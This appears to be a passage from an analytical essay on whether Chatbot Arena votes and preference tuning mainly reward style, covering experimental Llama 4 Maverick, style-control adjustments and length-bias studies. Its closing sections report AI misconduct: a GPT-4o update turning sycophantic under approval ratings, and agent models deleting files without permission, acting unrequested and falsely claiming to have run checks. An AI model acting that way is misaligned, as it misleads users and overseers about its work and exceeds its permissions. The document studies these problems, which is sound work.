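The control can also remove too little. It has no feature for jokes or compliments, although the tone classifier probably catches some of the flattery. When a model flatters nearly every user and voters enjoy it, any benefit that the style features miss is counted in the model's own β as if it were quality. Classifier mistakes have a similar effect, because they tend to make tone look less important than it is. Experimental Maverick was also an extreme case. The regression estimates one length coefficient from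 battles among all kinds of models, and that average may not hold for a model that answers simple questions with 1,000 words.

The comparison with the released Maverick has a different weakness, which is that the two models may differ in more than style. Goedecke takes the drop to 32nd place as a hint that "users might genuinely prefer slop". Mark Zuckerberg, in an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, said it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that could get near the top, and that the released version wasn't tuned for that at all. His remarks don't show what else the tuning changed.

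The tuning could have made the model worse at other things. Lambert writes in Interconnects that many open models have chased Arena scores while "destroying the model's performance on important skills like math or code". But he offers no test of experimental Maverick, and the little evidence on its accuracy suggests otherwise. Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits, including factual correctness. The experimental model's ten lowest scores against the released model run up to 0.01, and factual correctness is not among them, so on balance the judge did not find the experimental model less accurate.

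This is weak evidence, because the judge was a language model, and such judges can be biased toward longer answers. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues examined, GPT-4 Turbo favoured wordier answers (0.38) more than human experts did (0.30 and 0.32).

Surge AI believes that voters hardly notice errors. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Surge judged the votes by its own standards and had an interest in the result, since it sells the careful human judgments it says the Arena lacks. Findeis and colleagues found that Arena voters did favour the more factually correct answer (0.11), though they favoured the longer answer more strongly (0.16).

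Style and content changed together in the published battles, so an experiment could isolate the effect of style better than any of these comparisons. Researchers could rewrite the released Maverick's answers in the experimental model's style, keep the facts the same, and let visitors vote without knowing which was which. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

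## Does training on human preferences mainly teach style?

Preference tuning does teach style, but there is little evidence that it teaches mainly style. The best evidence comes from small models that researchers trained in 2023. Meta tuned Maverick to please people, but there is too little information about what else the tuning changed to tell whether it mainly affected style.

Even if voters reward style, it doesn't follow that preference tuning mainly teaches style. Critics argue that a company which optimizes for votes will change mostly style, and that most of the gains developers measure after preference tuning are therefore style as well. But voters might reward length a little and correctness a lot, in which case a developer would do best by improving both. Most developers also train for more than Arena votes. Meta's recipe for the released Maverick, for example, included a long stage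 of reinforcement learning on harder prompts.

The Maverick episode is mostly evidence about what happens when a company optimizes for votes. It provides little evidence about preference tuning in general, because both versions of the model probably had some of that tuning. Measuring what the tuning added would require comparing Maverick just before and just after it, and Meta's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

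### Do voters reward style?

They do, and not only on the Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from the company's chat application, which occasionally shows users an answer from the model they are using and one from a rival, and asks which is better. Scale AI has an interest in the results, because its leaderboard competes with the Arena and Meta had hired Scale AI's head three months before the report came out. But its voters are a different group from the Arena's, and most are casual users. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, and only 12.4% of the voters' prompts were about coding.

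An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures exaggerate the effect of length if the better models also write more. Scale AI therefore uses its own form of style control, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. The table shows how this adjustment changed some models' ranks.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | All three |
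|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Released Maverick | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most points when ratings were adjusted. Large differences remained after all three adjustments, with GPT-5 Chat leading the released Maverick by about 113 points, enough to win roughly 66% of battles between them. Voters were responding to something besides length and formatting, whether quality or some unmeasured charm. The released Maverick stayed at the bottom of a strong field of 13 models, so its low rank wasn't simply a penalty for short or plain answers.

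Some of what the adjustment removes is useful to readers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini ranked lower because they often sent plain text to an application that could display headings and lists. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. People have good reason to want clear presentation from a chatbot, since it is harder to find an answer in an unbroken block of text. There is less reason to favor an answer for its loading time, but users tended to prefer answers that took longer to arrive. They may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, though Scale AI says an unmeasured factor may explain the preference.

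Surge AI makes the harsher charge that voters choose style over truth. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Besides the cake pans, it cites a vote in which the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly said she speaks it on arriving in Oz. Anyone can check a fact like that, but Surge AI doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or how many of the disagreements concerned facts rather than taste.

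The 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret. If reviewers and voters each had to pick a winner, they would disagree half the time by chance, so 52% would mean that the votes contained no information about quality as Surge AI sees it. If ties and "both bad" counted as separate choices, chance alone would produce more disagreement, and 52% would be weaker evidence against the votes. Surge AI's interest in the result also goes beyond selling human judgments, because it runs several benchmarks of its own, including *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI tax agents.

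Agreement was much higher in the Arena founders' 2024 paper, where experts sided with voters 72% to 83% of the time. But those battles compared GPT-4 Turbo with clearly weaker models, so the better answer was often easy to spot. When models are closely matched, voters probably agree with experts less often, and style is more likely to decide the result.

### What changes when a developer trains for votes?

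Singh and colleagues ran the experiment that critics cite most often on this point. They fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the family behind Cohere's Command models, using the same settings each time. Data from Arena battles made up none of the first version's training mix, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of examples covering instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

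They then tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena users had written. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
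| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains from Arena data are highly specific and don't carry over to broader ability. MMLU alone is weak support for such a broad conclusion. It has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, and the drop from 66.5% to 65.9% could be chance. A short round of fine-tuning on conversations also wouldn't normally teach a model much of the chemistry or law that MMLU tests. A test of writing, coding or advice on prompts from outside the Arena would have been better evidence of whether the gains carry over.

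The experiment also doesn't show that the gains were stylistic. The researchers changed the mix of training examples rather than training the model to win votes, so this was not preference tuning in the usual sense. A model trained on more Arena conversations may learn the length and layout that voters like, but it may also get better at the puzzles and programming questions that Arena visitors tend to ask. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data, which would fit a model learning a style of answering, although other kinds of learning also show diminishing returns.

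Familiarity with the prompts may also have helped. Among the prompts that Cohere received through its own models on the site, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A company with recent Arena data can therefore prepare its model for some of the next month's prompts without improving the model's style or general ability.

Arena rejects the experiment's headline gain of 112%, which is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%. It objects that this is not a gain on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, with no human labels. The objection is fair, because language models are unreliable stand-ins for voters. Arena added evidence of this in September 2026, when it found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. GPT-4o, the judge in this experiment,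 might also have favoured a model whose answers had come to resemble its own, even though it was not judging its own answers.

On the other hand, the Arena's team published ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and the Arena's rankings. That correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained on the kind of data the test draws on, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the 70% model would have gained.

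Arena made a broader claim in the same reply: "Any non-trivial boost in Arena score has to come from substantial model improvements." This is close to right about luck in private testing, which adds only a few points, but Maverick is a reason to doubt that a large boost requires a better model.

Zuckerberg said Meta fairly easily tuned a version that voters liked far more than the released one. Arena's claim about "improvement" is true by definition if the word just means that voters like the model more, but then it can't help a developer choose a model. If it means that the model gets better at things people could verify elsewhere, the claim needs evidence that experimental Maverick solved more problems or made fewer mistakes, and Arena's reply contains none.

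Arena's style control exists because length and formatting can win points, which also counts against the claim that a higher score "has to" mean a better model. Maverick is a good reason to doubt that claim too, but it doesn't establish that the whole difference was style, since the experimental version kept a high rank after the style adjustment.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length?

The suspicion that preference tuning mostly makes answers longer predates the dispute over Maverick. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *A Long Way to Go*, using models with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on example answers. They applied RLHF with three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes from the technical question site StackExchange, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was prompted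 to write both a better and a worse reply.

They then ran the same training again, but replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. For comparison, they also took the original model, generated eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. The win rates in the table are against the original model, for which 50% would mean no improvement.

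| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that did not measure helpfulness did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. On WebGPT, nearly all of the rise in reward disappeared when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training.

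The last row makes it less likely that the judges simply liked long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Training it to write more had evidently changed its answers in other ways.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the explanation is RLHF's usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty discourages padding an answer with repetition, so the model may have had to reach the target length by adding description and detail. When they removed the penalty, the win rate of the model trained only for length fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though its answers got longer. In these experiments, then, a reward for length could replace the learned reward almost completely, but the answers improved in more than length.

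The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The WebGPT reward model agreed with people's preferences 61.5% of the time. After the researchers balanced its training data by length, its accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned to judge mostly by length. But a reward model need not depend so heavily on length. When they instead added specially constructed pairs to the training data, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly to 62.5%.

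These results are from 2023, and language models, which may have a length bias of their own, stood in for human judges. The pattern also varies, since about half of the reward gain on Stack had nothing to do with length. The original model's answers there were already close to the length limit, which left less to gain by writing more.

Later work confirms the bias more clearly than the conclusion critics draw from it. A short literature review by Scale AI reports that reward models and AI judges consistently favour long and heavily formatted answers regardless of quality, and that RLHF amplifies this. But research Arena published in November 2026 shows that a developer can also raise a model's Arena score by rewarding substance. In the method, called Interaction-as-a-Judge, an AI agent evaluates an application by operating it. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on these interactions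 raised the model's score by 50 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of battles against the earlier version.

The agent may have rewarded attractive design as well as working buttons. Even so, a voter can notice within seconds that an application fails when clicked, however good it looks, but may miss a false statement about a film. Preference data may therefore teach more substance where people can easily check the result.

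In October 2026, Arena also reported training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards based on explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live image leaderboard. This shows that votes can be effective training data, but because the researchers combined the two kinds of reward, it doesn't show what votes teach by themselves. Style is also a large part of what an image generator produces.

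### When approval misleads about more than style

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, OpenAI had a related problem with a model in public use. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and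 later called that decision wrong.

The ratings differ from Arena votes because users give them to a single answer in their own conversations, and the ratings were only one of several changes. But the comparison exposes a weakness in the argument that preference training mainly teaches style. Telling someone that a bad plan is good is a fault of content, which adjusting for length and formatting would not remove. Training on approval can make a model's advice worse as well as its prose longer. Experimental Maverick's habit of complimenting users' questions may have been a mild form of the same tendency, though nobody has shown that the model also endorsed users' mistakes.

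Arena has since added measures that don't depend on which answer people like. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account alongside human preference. On 8 October it introduced the Alignment Index, which compares the conduct of 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which they carried out tasks for users as agents. According to a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding, *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), the index's measures include taking actions nobody requested, attributing facts or statements to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is finished.

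Arena found that newer generations did better, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had never performed. A user who sees only a friendly final message might well approve of a model that has done either of these things.
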